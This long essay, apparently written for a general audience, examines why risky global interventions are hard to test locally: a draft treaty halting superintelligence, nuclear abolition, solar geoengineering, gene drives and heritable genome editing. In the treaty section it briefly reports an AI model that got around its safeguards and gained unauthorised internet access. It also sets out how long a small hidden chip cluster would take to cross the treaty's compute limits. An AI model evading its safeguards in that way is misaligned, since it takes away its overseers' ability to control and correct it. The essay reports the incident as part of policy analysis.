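Engineers can rule out small risks much faster by observing many units at once. An airline with 300 aircraft accumulates 300 aircraft-years of data in a year. A world treaty can be observed in only one world, so each year adds just one year of data.

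Showing that the treaty had reduced the risk would take far longer. Suppose it cut the annual risk from 1% to 0.5%. Researchers would need about 4,500 years of data under each regime to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. They would expect about 45 catastrophes without the treaty and 23 with it.

These calculations assume that the risk stays constant, but a treaty might grow stronger as governments get used to it, or weaker as they forget why they signed. The record is also a poor guide to the risk of a catastrophe that would kill everyone, because anyone who looks back will find that none has happened, however high the risk was.

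### Schelling and the abolitionists

The nuclear record is the longest available. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, and rival powers have had them since the first Soviet test in 1949. The 77 years since that test cannot rule out an annual risk of nuclear war of 3.8%, which would make a war within the next century about 98% likely. They also fit an annual risk of 0.1%, which would make it about 10% likely.

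The record favors lower risks, but only slightly. An annual risk of 1% would give a 46% chance of 77 quiet years, and a risk of 0.1% would give a 93% chance. Someone who thought the two risks equally likely in 1949 should now consider the lower one only about twice as likely as the higher.

Thomas Schelling, an American economist who won a Nobel prize for his work on conflict and cooperation, thought the nuclear powers should not give up this quiet for abolition. In *A World Without Nuclear Weapons?* (2009), he argued that governments would still know how to make the weapons after destroying them. Perhaps a dozen countries would keep plans to rebuild quickly and to strike their rivals' facilities first. Any serious crisis could then start a race to rearm, because whoever got the first few bombs could coerce or attack the rest.

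The American writer Jonathan Schell argued in *The Abolition* (1984) that the ability to rebuild would make a nuclear-free world safer. A government that cheated would expect its rivals to rearm soon afterwards, so it would have little to gain. Defenders of abolition add that rearming would take weeks or more, which would leave time to talk, whereas leaders today may have only minutes to decide whether a missile warning is real. In September 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that a satellite warning of five American missiles was false.

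Schelling and Schell both expected countries to keep the ability to rebuild, so they disagreed mainly about how much a lead of a few weeks would matter. If countries could hide and protect their weapons factories, the first to build ten bombs could not stop the others from building their own, and Schell's argument would be strong. Schelling's would be stronger if the first country could destroy the factories or dictate terms before anyone caught up.

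No country has ever lived in a world without nuclear weapons where countries knew how to build them. The world had no nuclear weapons before 1945, but nobody knew how to make them then. Japan today could probably build them fairly quickly, but it has American protection and nuclear-armed neighbours, so its restraint is not a test of universal abolition.

History since 1945 also doesn't clearly show whether keeping nuclear weapons is beneficial. Supporters of deterrence credit them with preventing another world war. But the computer scientist Aaron Clauset, who compared the post-war period with the pattern of wars since 1823, found in 2018 that the peace would have to last another 100 to 140 years to stand out statistically. Abolitionists cite false alarms such as the one Petrov faced. Somebody caught the mistake each time, and nobody knows how close any of these alarms came to causing a war.

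### A draft treaty to halt superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that studies the risks of advanced AI, has proposed a treaty with both difficulties. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) calls for a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would stop anyone from building AI substantially smarter than humans at all mental tasks until people know how to do it safely, which might take decades.

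The draft would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations in total, and would require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so the ban would cover new training at a scale that companies had already passed by 2025. People could keep using existing models.

To enforce the limits, the coalition would find existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory and check how their owners used them. Scher and colleagues think this is practical because frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips. In the 2026 conference version, they would at first give inspectors continuing physical access to the chips. They would also ban anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a common Nvidia chip, outside monitored sites. A hidden cluster of that size, running at 40%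 of its nominal speed, would pass the monitoring threshold of 10²² operations in about 18 days but would take about five years to reach the banned range, which starts at 10²⁴.

The treaty would also restrict research, because better methods get more ability out of the same computation. If researchers cut the computation needed for a given ability by two-thirds every year, then in five years a run of 10²⁴ operations would achieve what now takes about 2.4 × 10²⁶. The coalition would enforce the research restrictions partly through interviews and whistleblowers. This enforcement is probably the weakest part of the system, because checking what researchers think and discuss is harder than counting chips. Restricting research also makes the draft more intrusive than a limit on hardware alone.

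Scher and colleagues argue that a partial halt would achieve little. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, another developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

AI companies have recently run something like the one-power trial. In September 2026, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models after one of them got around its safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that the company said the pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it called for common standards so that careful developers would not lose out. On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it would delay its next large training run by at least six weeks and wait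 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve later ones. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that only a law could ensure wide compliance.

These pauses can show what a company loses by waiting and whether its engineers use the time well. But competitors kept working, so the pauses can't be used to measure how much safer everyone would be if all developers waited.

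Even a long global halt might not show whether the treaty was needed. Scher and colleagues say many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at about 10%. Suppose the chance of catastrophe over some decades was 10% without the treaty and zero with it. Avoiding catastrophe would then be certain with the treaty and 90% likely without it. People who lived through those decades safely would have learned almost nothing about whether they had needed the treaty, and opponents could claim that the lack of a catastrophe proved the danger had been imaginary.

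The case for the treaty therefore rests mainly on arguments about how advanced AI would behave. Supporters can add that governments could lift a halt later but could not reverse extinction. That is a reason to accept some drawbacks, but they could be large. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the treaty would mean giving up beneficial AI, creating some risk of authoritarian control and ending America's technological lead.

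Schelling's objection applies here too. Governments would still have chip factories and trained engineers, so a government that feared cheating might rush to restart its own programme first. The danger would depend on how quickly a country could turn a secret lead in AI into power over others, which nobody has observed.

Scher and colleagues also describe a version that would build up to the full agreement in stages. Early stages could reveal faults in chip tracking before anyone had given up much. But in the three-power example, a stage in which only two powers stopped would leave both worse off than before. Negotiators would do better to expand inspections first, then impose the burdensome limits on all the major powers at the same time.

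### Diplomacy in late 2026

Governments have not agreed to anything close to this. The United States and China resumed official AI talks in May 2026, after a gap that began in 2024, according to IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap*. In September they agreed to a continuing dialogue, as Berkowitz reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). They also plan a channel to warn each other of serious AI incidents.

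In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist, expects the channel to cover cases such as an AI agent breaking into computer systems in the other country. Both governments would first have to make their companies report such incidents, then agree which ones were serious enough to pass on. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most the relationship can bear.

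After Trump and Xi Jinping met on 19 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that neither side should launch a major military operation without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) is vaguer. In it, Xi calls for AI to remain under human control but does not mention military operations. Neither account describes a way to check compliance. In a November speech quoted in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), Bessent also said the two countries expected to share methods for testing advanced models before release.

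On the same day, Trump told other leaders that the United States opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US opposes globalist regulation of AI* (2026). He and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

In the United States, Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. According to IANS, the one-page accord calls for each company to have internal controls, a safety team, independent audits or evaluations, and a board committee to follow up on problems. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the accord's commitments are voluntary but may influence what people regard as reasonable conduct.

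The government has little capacity to check the results. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports that the federal centre for assessing AI models receives $10 million a year, has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research.

### Rehearsing the inspections

Governments can still test parts of a treaty separately, and they have the most experience doing this with nuclear inspections. In Field Test 34, a 1967 US government exercise, inspectors watched workers dismantle weapons, some of them fake. Inspectors with more access were better at spotting the fakes, but they also learned more secrets about the real weapons.

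Rivals can run such tests together. In July 1989, American and Soviet scientists took radiation detectors aboard the Soviet cruiser *Slava*, which carried a real nuclear warhead on a cruise missile. A detector on the launch tube picked up uranium and plutonium.

Britain and Norway rehearsed dismantling a nuclear weapon in Norway in 2009. Norway played a nuclear power with a mock weapon that contained radioactive cobalt, and Britain played a country without nuclear weapons that sent inspectors. The teams found that inspectors could follow the weapon through the process without learning its secrets. A remaining difficulty was how inspectors could be sure that the object had been a real weapon.

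The monitoring network for the treaty banning all nuclear tests detected all six North Korean nuclear explosions between 2006 and 2017. But the treaty itself has never entered into force, because 44 named states must ratify it and several, including the United States and China, have not.

Governments could rehearse inspections of AI chips in a similar way. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, say that frontier AI development can be constrained in ways outsiders can verify and audit. To test this, one team could hide banned training runs in a data centre while another tried to find them.

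If the inspectors found 20 out of 20, the formula for quiet years would still allow a miss rate of up to 14%, and finding 300 out of 300 would lower that limit to 1%. The teams could finish those trials in months or years, and a failure would do them little harm.

The result would apply only to the concealment methods the first team had tried and the places the inspectors could visit. Before the 1991 Gulf War, international inspectors regularly checked Iraq's declared nuclear material and found nothing seriously wrong. Meanwhile, Iraq ran a secret weapons programme, partly in uninspected buildings at the same site.

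A treaty may collapse even when governments detect a violation. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to eliminate their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned missile, which Russia denied. After years of failed talks, the United States left the treaty in 2019. President Trump also complained that China, which had never joined, was free to build such missiles. An inspection exercise can test whether a team would find a hidden missile or training run, but not whether governments would keep to a treaty after finding one while a rival outside it gained an advantage.

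## Solar geoengineering and gene drives, where a test cannot be fenced in

Solar geoengineering means cooling the Earth by reflecting a little more sunlight back into space. In the most studied method, aircraft would release sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, the layer of air above most weather. The gas would form tiny reflective droplets, and winds would spread them around the world, so a country could not opt out as it can with a treaty. Gene drives raise a similar difficulty, because a genetic change that spreads by breeding may not stay where researchers release it.

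### The case that testing means full-scale use

In 2010 the climate scientists Alan Robock, Ben Kravitz and Georgiy Stenchikov and the philosopher Martin Bunzl argued that nobody could test stratospheric geoengineering without carrying it out at full scale. They accepted that scientists could try out nozzles on aircraft and watch droplets form for the first few minutes or hours. But they gave two reasons why these tests would reveal little about a full programme.

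One reason concerns how the droplets grow. A small test releases gas into clean air, where it forms new droplets. A lasting programme would release gas into air that already contained droplets, and much of the gas would make those droplets bigger. If droplets double in width, the same amount of sulphur makes only an eighth as many. Each one blocks about four times as much light, so together they block half as much as before. Bigger droplets also fall out of the sky sooner. The cooling per tonne therefore depends on how many tonnes are already up there, and a test in clean air would make it look too high. Scientists still disagree by a factor of two about some of the basic physics of these particles, according to Roberts (2026), in *Should we block some sunlight to cool the planet?*

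The other reason is that temperature and rainfall already vary a great deal from year to year. Two volcanoes put about 1.5 million and 2 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere in 2008 and 2009, and nobody could distinguish their effect on the climate from ordinary variation. In simulations that Robock and his colleagues cited, releasing 5 million tonnes a year cooled the planet but also reduced summer rainfall in Africa and Asia, which could affect food and water for more than 2 billion people. A much smaller release might seem harmless only because normal variation in the monsoons hid its effect.

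In Robock's simulations, particles released in the Arctic, where some researchers had suggested confining a test, cooled the air as far south as the latitude of Cairo and weakened the same monsoons. A long test would also be hard to end. The industries involved would lobby to continue it, and if greenhouse gases had kept building up, temperatures would rise quickly once the injections stopped.

By 2011 this had become the conventional view and was discouraging research proposals, according to Geoengineering Politics' *Does Testing Really Equal Deployment?* (2011).

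### Strength against duration

In *Can we test geoengineering?* (2011), MacMynowski, Keith and colleagues replied that a weaker intervention could give useful results within a decade. Their main idea was to switch the cooling on and off every few years. A small, steady cooling would be hard to distinguish from slow changes with other causes, but few other things would make temperatures fall and rise on the same schedule. The off periods would also provide the comparison that no place on Earth could.

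They worked out how long this would take with a climate model in which they dimmed and brightened the sun in regular cycles. The typical error of the estimate, as a share of the response being measured, is

σ = 1/(s · u · √N)

Here u is the strength of the test in watts per square metre, N is its length in years, and s is the size of the response relative to natural variation in a one-year test of one watt per square metre. For comparison, doubling the carbon dioxide in the air traps about 3.7 extra watts per square metre. Because N is under a square root, doubling the strength of a test improves it as much as running it four times as long.

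With their values of s, a test at one watt would take the following number of years:

| What researchers measure | s | Years for an error of 50% | Years for an error of 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average global temperature | 0.83 | 6 | 23 |
| Rainfall over all land | 0.66 | 9 | 37 |
| Temperature in India | 0.33 | 37 | 147 |
| Rainfall in India | 0.27 | 55 | 219 |

At half a watt, every figure in the last two columns would be four times as large.

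The claim about a single decade rests on a test of 0.4 watts. The formula gives a typical error of about 95% for global temperature, so the test could hardly measure the response. But MacMynowski and colleagues calculate that it could still establish, with 90% confidence, that the true temperature response to a forcing as large as that of doubled carbon dioxide would be no more than 1.5°C above the estimate.

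That limit is loose, since the true figure could still be 3.5°C if the estimate was 2°C. When they wrote, climate scientists already thought the corresponding figure for carbon dioxide was very likely between 1°C and 3°C. By 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had narrowed the range to 1.2°C to 2.4°C without any such test.

### What the reply leaves open

Regional rainfall is the most important open question. An estimate of Indian rainfall would take fifty-five years and might still be wrong by half. A quick on-off test would also make the summer monsoon look more fragile than it would be under a steady programme, because land cools faster than the sea and the monsoon depends on the difference in temperature between them. In the model, a two-year cycle could change Indian rainfall about seven times as much, per degree of global cooling, as a gradual change did.

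A short test would instead understate the effect on temperature. The oceans take decades to respond, so in the model the lasting effect on global temperature was about 3.5 times the effect measured over a four-year cycle. Researchers would need a climate model to estimate the long-term effects from the short-term ones, although one reason for the test was to check climate models. MacMynowski and colleagues acknowledge that a short test could not reveal feedbacks that take longer to appear, such as changes in ocean currents.

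Researchers would learn even less about individual places. For most areas a few hundred kilometres across, detecting a change in temperature from a one-watt test would take more than 50 years, and detecting a change in rainfall would take longer still. MacMynowski and colleagues point out that such changes would also be small, but a small change in the odds can matter to many people. If a test raised the yearly chance of a failed monsoon from 10% to 13%, it would cause one extra failure every 33 years on average, and a ten-year record would be too short to show the increase.

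The reply also doesn't resolve the droplet problem, because MacMynowski and colleagues dimmed the sun in their model instead of adding particles, and they treat droplet growth as a separate issue. Real droplets would also blur the on-off pattern. Roberts says they typically stay in the stratosphere for 12 to 18 months. If a constant fraction of the remaining droplets disappeared each month, between 14% and 26% would still be there after two years without injections.

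Robock and his colleagues were therefore too pessimistic about measuring the effect on global temperature, but largely right about rainfall, and nobody has answered their point about droplets. The two groups also disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. A one-watt test would offset more than a quarter of the warming influence of doubled carbon dioxide, and MacMynowski and colleagues accept that people could fairly call it "sub-scale deployment". Like Popper's national sales tax, it would change only one thing, but for everyone.

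### What volcanoes and cleaner ships can show

The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines put about 20 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere. The gas formed droplets that cooled the planet by about 0.5°C the next year, and the planet warmed again as they fell. Scientists also measured some loss of ozone and a large drop in Asian summer monsoon rainfall.

Pinatubo is good evidence that sulphur in the stratosphere cools the Earth, and scientists can check whether their models reproduce what followed. But it was a single injection into fairly clean air, so it could not show how droplets grow when aircraft add more sulphur every month. The droplets also fell before the oceans had fully responded. If MacMynowski and colleagues' reasoning is right, the eruption probably reduced rainfall more per degree of cooling than steady injections would. Robock's simulations of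 steady injections also produced drier summers, however, so the worry about monsoons does not depend on Pinatubo alone.

Sulphur particles from ships' exhaust brighten low clouds over the ocean. In 2020, a global rule sharply cut the sulphur allowed in ships' fuel, which created an experiment in removing these particles rather than adding them. OKDIARIO's *The sky could become a climate shield* reports a NASA finding that the bright cloud lines behind ships fell to record-low levels. This is useful evidence about marine cloud brightening, a proposal to spray sea salt into low clouds, but much weaker evidence about the stratosphere, where particles last for over a year instead of days or weeks.

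It is also hard to say how much the rule warmed the planet. Most estimates of the extra energy it let in are between a little under 0.1 and about 0.2 watts per square metre. Even at 0.2 watts, the typical error after six years, according to the formula, is about two and a half times the temperature response. A single permanent change is harder to detect than an on-off pattern, and a pandemic and a strong El Niño, a natural warming of the Pacific, came soon after this one. Scientists can compare clouds in shipping lanes with clouds nearby, but this doesn't measure the warming, which spreads to both areas. Regional comparisons of economic policy have a similar problem, known as the missing intercept.

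### Outdoor experiments in late 2026

Nobody has run anything close to the test that MacMynowski and colleagues described. SRM360's *Outdoor SRM Experiments* lists three cancelled projects. In 2012 British researchers dropped a plan to spray water from a balloon with a long hose after it emerged that two of them held a related patent. The Swedish government stopped a Harvard balloon flight planned for 2021, perhaps partly because the Indigenous Saami Council objected. Marcus reports in *Companies are coming up with plans to block out the sun* that the city council of Alameda, California, ended a test of sea-salt spray in 2024 after residents complained that nobody had consulted them.

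ARIA, a British research agency, probably runs the largest public programme. Symes (2026), in *Exploring Climate Cooling*, puts it at £56.8 million for 22 projects. Five include outdoor experiments, and in April three of those were still in the first stage of planning. ARIA's *Exploring Climate Cooling* states that the effects of every experiment must disappear within 24 hours or be fully reversible. In the only experiment that concerns the stratosphere, a glider will carry milligrams of mineral dust up in a container and bring all of it back.

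These rules make the experiments safe but also prevent them from measuring how the climate responds. Larger releases would hardly help. POST's *Governance of solar radiation modification research*, a briefing for the British parliament, counts releases of up to 1,000 tonnes as intermediate in scale, but the 2009 volcano released 2,000 times that upper limit without measurably affecting the climate. Experiments at these scales can still improve models by showing how particles form, age and clump together.

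Private companies have moved faster. Make Sunsets, an American start-up, sells "cooling credits" for balloons filled with sulphur dioxide. It says it has released 213 of them, according to LatestLY's *Why Scientists Warn of Privately Funded Geoengineering*, but the amounts are too small to have a measurable effect. Mexico banned such releases after the company launched balloons there. The company has enough cash for about 13 more months, according to Kloosterman (2026), in *What happened to Make Sunsets?*

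Stardust Solutions, an Israeli-American company, has raised $75 million to develop its own reflective particles and hopes to sell the technology to governments (Green Prophet, *Stardust's solar geoengineered $10 billion plan to blot out the sun*, 2026). It planned its first outdoor tests for as early as April 2026 (IO+, *Serious concerns about Stardust's sunlight-reflecting particles*, 2026). *Decision-Making on Sunlight Reflection Technology Needs Measurement* (Kushnir, 2026), a December article co-written by one of the company's founders, proposes using engineered particles to help develop measuring tools. Better instruments would reduce errors in tracking the particles but would not reduce the variability of the monsoon.

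In April 2026 the Council of the European Union called for a moratorium on deploying solar geoengineering, and in May the United Nations Environment Programme published a working paper that stressed how little small outdoor experiments can reveal. Church, who campaigns against the technology, objects in *Développements récents en géo-ingénierie solaire* (2026) that the UN paper still recommended more research. She wants governments to ban solar geoengineering because nobody can test its effects without using it for a long time on a large scale.

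Supporters of research see the same uncertainty as a reason to study the method further. In October more than 250 people attended a summit on climate interventions in Reykjavik, according to *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (Heatmap News, 2026). *A Plan to Answer the Sunlight Reflection Question* (Gruener, 2026) lists 45 research activities that might help governments decide whether anyone could ever use the method responsibly. Gruener's organisation funds and coordinates such research. If Robock and MacMynowski are both right about rainfall, though, governments would still have to decide without good evidence about some of the places most at risk.

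### How a gene drive spreads

A gene drive is a genetic change that an animal passes on to nearly all of its offspring, instead of the usual half. Researchers hope to use drives against the mosquitoes that carry malaria, which killed about 610,000 people in 2024, according to UA.News' *African countries seek control over gene drive decisions*. Each mosquito has two copies of most genes, one from each parent. When only one copy carries the drive, the drive cuts the other, and the cell repairs the cut by copying the drive into it.

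If this copying always works, the drive does no harm to its carriers, and mosquitoes mate at random, the share of gene copies without the drive is squared each generation. When the drive starts in 1% of copies, the share without it falls from 99% to 98%, then 96%, then 92%. The drive reaches 47% of copies after six generations and more than 99% after nine, while an ordinary harmless gene would stay at about 1%.

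Releasing a hundredth as many mosquitoes delays the spread by only about seven generations, probably less than a year. Real drives would spread more slowly, because some of the copying fails and many drives reduce fertility. But a drive of this kind has almost no adoption threshold, so a few insects carried to the next valley by the wind or a lorry could start the process again. Dialogue Earth's *Uganda weighs a radical malaria fix* notes that nobody could recall the altered genes and that their spread across borders might be inevitable. A sea would slow them, which is one reason some researchers have studied the islands of São Tomé and Príncipe as a possible trial site.

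### Drives that run out

Scientists have tried to make local trials possible again by designing genetic changes that die out on their own. The simplest approach is to leave out the gene drive. Target Malaria, a research consortium, has bred mosquitoes that produce mostly male offspring, and males do not bite. Without a drive, natural selection soon removes the change, so researchers would have to release large numbers of mosquitoes to have much effect.

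A split drive puts the gene for the cutting enzyme elsewhere in the mosquito's DNA, where it is inherited normally. The drive spreads only while that gene is present, and the gene becomes rarer as wild mosquitoes breed with the released ones. The American biologist Kevin Esvelt and his colleagues extended this idea to a chain of elements, called a daisy-chain drive. In a chain of three, element C helps B spread and B helps A spread, but nothing helps C. As C dies out, B stops spreading, and then A does too. More links let the drive spread further before it stops.

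Other gene drives spread only if their carriers make up a large share of the local population, so the drive dies out when a few carriers migrate into an unmodified population. The same kind of adoption threshold that ruined the file format's pilot makes a pilot of these drives easier to contain.

A trial of a self-limiting drive could show whether modified mosquitoes survive outdoors, find mates and reduce biting. It would be less informative about a self-sustaining drive. Unmodified mosquitoes would keep flying into the trial area, so malaria might fall less than it would if the drive covered the whole region. The trial would also end before anyone saw how predators and rival insects adjusted to the loss of a species across a continent.

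Cage tests can also miss rare mutations that make mosquitoes resistant to a gene drive. Suppose one gene copy in 10 million mutates each generation in a way that blocks the drive. In a cage of 1,000 mosquitoes watched for 20 generations, the chance of seeing such a mutation is about 0.4%. In a region with a billion mosquitoes, about 200 would appear every generation, and natural selection would favour them if the drive made other females infertile. NewsGhana's *Gene-Modified Males Could Collapse Malaria Mosquito Populations* reports that one Target Malaria drive eliminated caged populations without producing resistance. This is encouraging, and mosquitoes breed fast enough for scientists to watch many generations, which they cannot do with heritable changes in humans. But the result does not rule out resistance too rare to appear in a cage.

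No one has yet released gene-drive mosquitoes into the wild. NewsGhana's *Inside the science* describes how researchers test them in small cages, then in larger indoor enclosures, and use models to predict what would happen outside. Target Malaria hopes to begin field trials in an African country by 2030. In Tanzania, a separate team presented drive mosquitoes designed to stop malaria from passing to people, according to The Citizen's *Tanzania scientists develop gene-drive mosquito technology in major malaria breakthrough* (2026).

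Governments have resisted even modified mosquitoes without a gene drive. Target Malaria made one small release of its mostly-male strain in Burkina Faso on 11 August 2025. Later that month the government halted the project and ordered the remaining samples destroyed, according to Pulse Ghana's *Here’s why Capt. Traoré banned Bill Gates-backed ‘modified mosquito’ project*.

Ifedayo Adetifa, a former head of Nigeria's disease control agency, wants African countries to make the final decision about releases and has asked who would be liable for harm and how anyone could stop a release, UA.News reports. Stopping a self-sustaining drive would probably mean releasing a second drive to overwrite the first, and scientists would have tested the second only in cages too.

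## Heritable changes to human beings, whose effects take generations

Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of eggs, sperm or early embryos so that the people who grow from them can pass the change on to their children. The most obvious obstacle to testing it is time, because a dozen human generations take more than three centuries, while mosquitoes can go through as many in a year.

Two other obstacles can make local testing difficult. The effects of a change may depend on how many people have it, as with the new file format, and a change to people's feelings or values also alters the people who will judge whether it went well. Each obstacle can arise without the others. Curing a rare childhood disease is hard to test mainly because the effects take generations to appear, while making everyone taller is hard to test mainly because the effects depend on how many people are taller. A drug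 that made people kinder could change how they judge the drug within hours, even if nobody inherited anything.

### Following edited people and their children

In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. A Chinese court sent him to prison for three years. *Heritable Human Genome Editing* (2020), a report by an international commission of the National Academies and the Royal Society, called for evidence from cultured cells, animals and early human embryos before anyone attempted another such pregnancy. But it accepted that safety "could only be fully determined through human use".

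Doctors should not use genetically edited embryos until they know that doing so is reasonably safe, but they cannot know that until somebody has done it. *Initial heritable genome editing* (Ranisch, Trettenbach and Arnason, 2022) calls this the translational dilemma. Every new drug raises a version of the problem, but the first adults to take a drug can agree to the risk, while a child born from an edited embryo and that child's descendants cannot.

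Official bodies have mostly responded by asking for long-term follow-up. The US National Academies in 2017 and Britain's Nuffield Council on Bioethics in 2018 both suggested monitoring later generations as well as the edited children. South Africa's 2024 guidelines required researchers to monitor edited people for life, according to *Heritable human genome editing and the politics of law*. *Human germline genome editing is illegal in Canada* points out that there is little precedent for monitoring descendants who never agreed to join a study.

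Some harms would stay hidden for decades. An accidental mutation might raise the risk of bowel cancer at 50 without affecting the person in childhood. Other harms could skip the edited person. If editing damages a gene on one of a girl's two X chromosomes, the healthy copy on the other will often protect her. But each of her sons has an even chance of inheriting the damaged copy, and a boy has no second X chromosome to make up for it. Damage to other genes may matter only when a child inherits a faulty copy from each parent, which might not happen for many generations.

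Suppose edited people have their own children at 30, on average, and researchers want to follow both generations to the age of 70:

| What researchers want to observe | Years after the first births |
|---|---|
| Birth defects and early development | 0 to 5 |
| Whether edited people can have children, and the children's health at birth | about 30 |
| Diseases that edited people develop by 70 | 70 |
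| Diseases that their children develop by 70 | about 100 |

If recruitment took ten years, a study whose first babies were born in 2030 would finish around 2140, after the researchers who designed it had died. If 3% of participants dropped out each year, only about 400 of 1,000 edited children would remain at age 30, and about 120 at 70. Dropout has already been a problem with mitochondrial replacement, in which doctors use a donor egg to avoid passing on certain diseases. Ranisch and colleagues report that some parents refused to let researchers monitor their children or later withdrew consent, and researchers lost touch with others who moved. Governments could make monitoring compulsory, but that would mean overriding the wishes of people who had never volunteered.

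The study would probably start small, too, because the commission would at first allow editing only for serious diseases caused by a single gene, and mainly for the extremely rare couples whose embryos would all inherit the disease. If none of the first 50 children suffered a particular harm, the risk of that harm could still be as high as 5.8%, by the formula for quiet years.

Better technology would not shorten a human generation. Origin Genomics, a New York start-up, is testing gene editors designed with the help of AI, according to NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026). If AI cut the time needed to design an editor from a year to a day, researchers would still wait about 30 years for the edited people to have children. Faster progress could even make the results less useful, because doctors would have moved on to other methods by the time the results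 arrived. A study of children edited with 2018 tools can show whether a particular genetic variant is good for people, but it reveals much less about the accidental damage a newer tool might cause.

### Laws, companies and embryo research

No country has a law that explicitly permits heritable editing, according to Wits University's *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing* (2026). Diena.lt's *Genetiškai redaguoti kūdikiai* reports that about 70 countries ban pregnancies from edited embryos. South Africa's research ethics council withdrew its guidance on heritable editing in 2025 after scientists, lawyers and patient groups objected, and a national meeting in October 2026 did not decide what should replace it.

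Japan's parliament passed a law in July 2026 that makes implanting an edited embryo punishable by up to ten years in prison, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Enacts Bill to Regulate Gene-Edited "Designer Babies"*. Basic research remains legal. The ban takes effect on 24 July 2027, and a Japanese specialist quoted in UA.News' *Japan to introduce penalties for reproductive genome editing* (2026) says that new safety data could justify revising it. But while Japan bans all pregnancies from edited embryos, it will produce no human safety data of its own.

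The United States bars its drug regulator from considering a trial of embryo editing for pregnancies, and several companies hope to change that. Truthdig's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* says that reporting in 2025 identified Bootstrap Bio, Preventive and Manhattan Genomics as start-ups interested in such editing. Manhattan Genomics closed in March 2026, and its co-founder Cathy Tie then started Origin. She told NPR that she wants only to prevent disease and hopes to gather enough data to persuade Congress to lift the ban. Robin Lovell-Badge, a biologist at the Francis Crick Institute in London, worries that a mistake made in haste would set the field back.

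Laboratory methods have improved quickly. The older CRISPR-Cas9 method cuts both strands of the DNA, while base editing nicks only one, as IOCB Prague's *A study in Nature sheds new light on DNA repair* (2026) explains. In June 2026, Dieter Egli's team at Columbia University reported using base editing on human embryos without causing chromosomal abnormalities. However, according to Scientific American, most of the embryos were mosaic, meaning their cells did not all have the same DNA. Hurt's *A New Gene Editing Technique May Reduce Some CRISPR Risks* (2026) reports that the researchers themselves called clinical use premature.

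The two girls born from He's experiment are now eight, and nobody has reported any problems. Their good health, if the reports are complete, is weak evidence even about childhood diseases and no evidence about cancer at 50 or the health of their sons. Some people nevertheless took the experiment as a sign that editing is safe.

### Height, exams and disease resistance

If the safety problem were solved, parents might want edits that give a child an advantage. The British economist Fred Hirsch used the term "positional goods" for things whose value to one person depends on how much others have, such as a good place in a queue.

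Such an advantage disappears if everyone gets it. Suppose scores on a medical school's entrance exam follow a bell curve with an average of 500 and a standard deviation of 100, and the top fifth of candidates, those scoring above 584, get in. Adding 50 points to one randomly chosen candidate's score would raise the chance of a place from 20% to 37%. If every candidate gained 50 points, the cut-off would rise to 634 and the chance would stay at 20%. Patients might still benefit if the extra points reflected greater ability, but not if they came only from being better at exams.

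Making everyone taller could do more harm than good. Tall people earn more on average, partly because others compare them with shorter people. If everyone grew by ten centimetres, nobody would gain an advantage over anyone else, but everyone would need more food and longer beds. Tall people also have a somewhat higher risk of cancer. A pilot could therefore delight the parents who took part and still lead to a change that left everyone slightly worse off.

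The American philosopher Allen Buchanan thinks critics of enhancement pay too much attention to such contests. In *Beyond Humanity?* (2011), he compares biological enhancements with older enhancements such as literacy and numeracy. These made people more productive, and much of the benefit went to others. Some also became more useful as they spread, because someone who can read gains more when many other people can write. If a genetic change that improved memory or reasoning had similar effects, a small trial would understate its value.

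Buchanan shows that an enhancement need not be competitive, but we cannot tell from his examples whether a new one would be. Average scores on intelligence tests rose by roughly three points a decade in many rich countries during the twentieth century. This was close to universal adoption of an enhancement, since nearly everyone changed together. Yet psychologists still disagree about how much of the rise was a real gain in intelligence, and nobody can cleanly separate its effects from those of longer schooling, better food and new machines. Raising intelligence by gene editing would also require changing many genes, and the National Academies and the Royal Society warn that improving one trait might often raise the risk of some disease.

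Resistance to infection fits Buchanan's argument better. If each person with a virus infects three others when nobody is immune, an epidemic would reach about 94% of the population. The first person with a gene for complete resistance protects only himself. Once more than two-thirds have the gene, each infected person infects fewer than one other on average, and an outbreak dies out before it reaches most people without the gene. A pilot would correctly show that the gene protects its carriers, but not that the last third of the population hardly needs it, which matters if editing carries its own risks. Wits University adds that achieving population immunity this way would require IVF on an enormous scale, when vaccines can often provide the same immunity.

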